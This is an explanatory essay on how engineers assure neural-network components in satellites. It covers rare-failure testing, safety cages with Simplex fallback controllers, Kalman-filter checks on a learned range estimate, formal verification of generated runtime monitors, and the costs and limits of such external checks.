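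A monitor's miss rate is harder to bound than its false-alarm rate because real faults are rare. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of worn bearings would take about 300 of them, all detected. The second mission in ESA's public benchmark has only 31 anomalies, so a monitor that detected them all could still have a miss rate of about 9%.

Engineers can run fewer simulations by directing them towards failures. ECSS mentions subset simulation, which divides a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. For a pointing failure with a probability of one in a million, engineers could simulate 1,000 flights, keep the 10% with the largest pointing errors, and generate new flights similar to those. Six such stages can reach the failure, since 0.1⁶ is one in a million, and they take about 6,000 simulations instead of several million. But the result depends on the simulator and on the assumed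 probabilities of faults and disturbances, and the search may miss a failure if the flights that come close to failing are unlike those that fail.

### Limits outside the network

A safety cage does not require the network to be right. Engineers first define the catastrophic states that the satellite must never reach, then choose a safety invariant, a condition that keeps the satellite far enough from those states that it can still recover. ECSS calls the steps that maintain this invariant interventions and distinguishes two kinds. An inhibition prevents a change, for example by blocking a command to raise the pressure above what a pipe can bear. An action forces a change, such as switching to another controller.

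Simplex is a pattern of the second kind. An unverified, high-performance controller operates the system most of the time. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the state approaches the edge of the safe region. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace the pattern to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and describe its later use in aircraft and spacecraft.

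The edge depends on how quickly the fallback controller can act. Suppose the example satellite's camera must never point within 20° of the Sun. The fallback controller needs one second to take over and can then slow the satellite's turn by 0.01° per second every second. If the satellite is turning towards the Sun at ω degrees per second, it will turn a further ω × 1 s + ω²/(2 × 0.01) degrees before it stops.

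| Situation | Angle needed to stop | Latest switch, measured from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Turning at 0.1° per second | 0.6° | 20.6° |
| Turning at 0.5° per second | 13.0° | 33.0° |
| Turning at 0.5° per second with half the braking torque | 25.5° | 45.5° |

Designers could easily miss the problem in the last row. The fallback controller uses the same wheels as the network, so a wheel fault weakens both. If the decision module assumed full torque and switched at 33°, the camera would end up 7.5° from the Sun. Designers could assume the worst case and always switch at 45.5°, but this would interrupt many safe turns. Alternatively, the module could adjust the limit using an estimate of the available torque, but that estimate would have to be reliable.

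In one of ECSS's spacecraft examples, an image-recognition network estimates the distance to another satellite during a rendezvous. A Kalman filter, which combines a model of the motion with measurements, calculates a range in which the distance should lie. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on its other sensors or move away. This check should work well against sudden errors. But if the filter also used the network's accepted estimates as measurements, a slowly growing error could shift the expected range too, so the filter needs an independent source of information.

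ECSS presents this as a design and reports no test results. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company MSBAI and describe its product, report a result for collision risk in orbit. In their system, a learned model makes predictions, but a validated orbital calculation takes precedence. The system scored highest of five methods, ahead of fully fine-tuned language models, and its results varied several times less between training runs. They conclude that the safer design is no less accurate. This is encouraging, but the score measures how well the system assesses risk, not how often the orbital calculation stopped a dangerous decision.

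The checks themselves can be wrong. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) distinguish between validating a monitor (showing that it enforces the intended property) and verifying it (showing that its code matches its specification). They work with Copilot, a tool that NASA and others use to generate monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Their verifier proves that the generated C code gives the same outputs as the specification for every stream of inputs. It also uncovered errors in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of zero. Copilot's developers have fixed these errors.

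The friction check for the example satellite could pass such a proof and still fail validation if the programmer had written the exception for cold wheels into the specification, because the code would then match the specification.

### Why engineers might not need to look inside

Together, these methods are a serious argument against spending effort on understanding a network's internals. A safety cage that keeps the camera from pointing at the Sun works whether the bad command comes from a gap in the training data, a flipped bit or a cause nobody has thought of. An explanation of the network cannot stop a command, and it may be wrong. ECSS recommends safety cages because they let designers set aside many of the difficulties specific to machine learning.

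Satellite engineers already work this way with hardware. The fault handling Olive described replaces a whole sensor or processor without identifying which part of it failed. Grosvenor and colleagues would treat learned components similarly, letting them propose actions but never decide whether those actions are safe. They also reject a network's confidence estimate as a safety check, because it can fail in the same cases as the network. The argument fits the FAA's preference for measured performance.

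Much of this case holds for the corrector. Engineers can state the limits on torque, turning rate and pointing, and they have a nominal controller to fall back on. For instance, simple code could block any correction above 0.02 newton-metres, and a reviewer could read that code in a minute.

The case for the health monitor is harder to make, because nobody can write the requirement in a form that a tool could prove. "Raise an alarm for every worn bearing" has to be restated as a condition on telemetry. If engineers could state exactly which telemetry windows come from worn bearings, they could use that statement as the monitor instead of a network. They therefore prove properties they can state, such as local robustness. A network that has learned not to raise an alarm for worn bearings in the cold may be perfectly robust there, because it gives the same wrong answer for every similar window.

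External checks also cover the monitor only partly. Unlike a camera turning towards the Sun, a wrong alarm from the monitor crosses no physical boundary that a check could detect. The friction estimate can back up the monitor only for faults that the estimate can also detect. Ground analysts can back it up only if the fault develops slowly enough for them to respond.

Some spacecraft, such as a lunar lander close to the surface, also have no safe state to switch to, whereas a satellite in orbit can usually stop its turn and wait. ECSS warns that even switching to a sound back-up may take the system through unsafe states. Its handbook suggests that a lander should give the conventional distance estimate more weight as the surface gets closer, to make a late change of controller less likely.

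Switching to a fallback also reduces availability. *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, by Nagano and Schaub, notes that reaction-wheel faults frequently put satellites into safe mode, causing them to miss imaging opportunities. If a cage put the example satellite into safe mode unnecessarily four times a year, and each recovery took three days, the mission would lose about 3% of its time. Wider limits would reduce these interruptions but leave less room to recover. ECSS suggests penalising the network during training for coming close to the limits, which should make interventions rarer. It also says that safety cages restrict what learned components can do, and expects that better methods for explaining and verifying networks will eventually make the cages unnecessary.

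After an intervention, somebody has to decide whether to switch the network back on. The logs that ECSS recommends would show the rejected command and the telemetry that led to it. A verification tool could find nearby inputs that produce the same error, and tests could show how often it occurs in simulation. From these, an investigator might learn that the corrector commands too much torque when wheel 2 is cold and the satellite is turning quickly. The investigator would still not know whether the network was responding to the temperature, the speed or something correlated with them in the training data. If the real cause was the speed and the team retrained the network with more data from cold wheels, the new version could pass every repeated test at low speed and still make the same error in the next fast turn.
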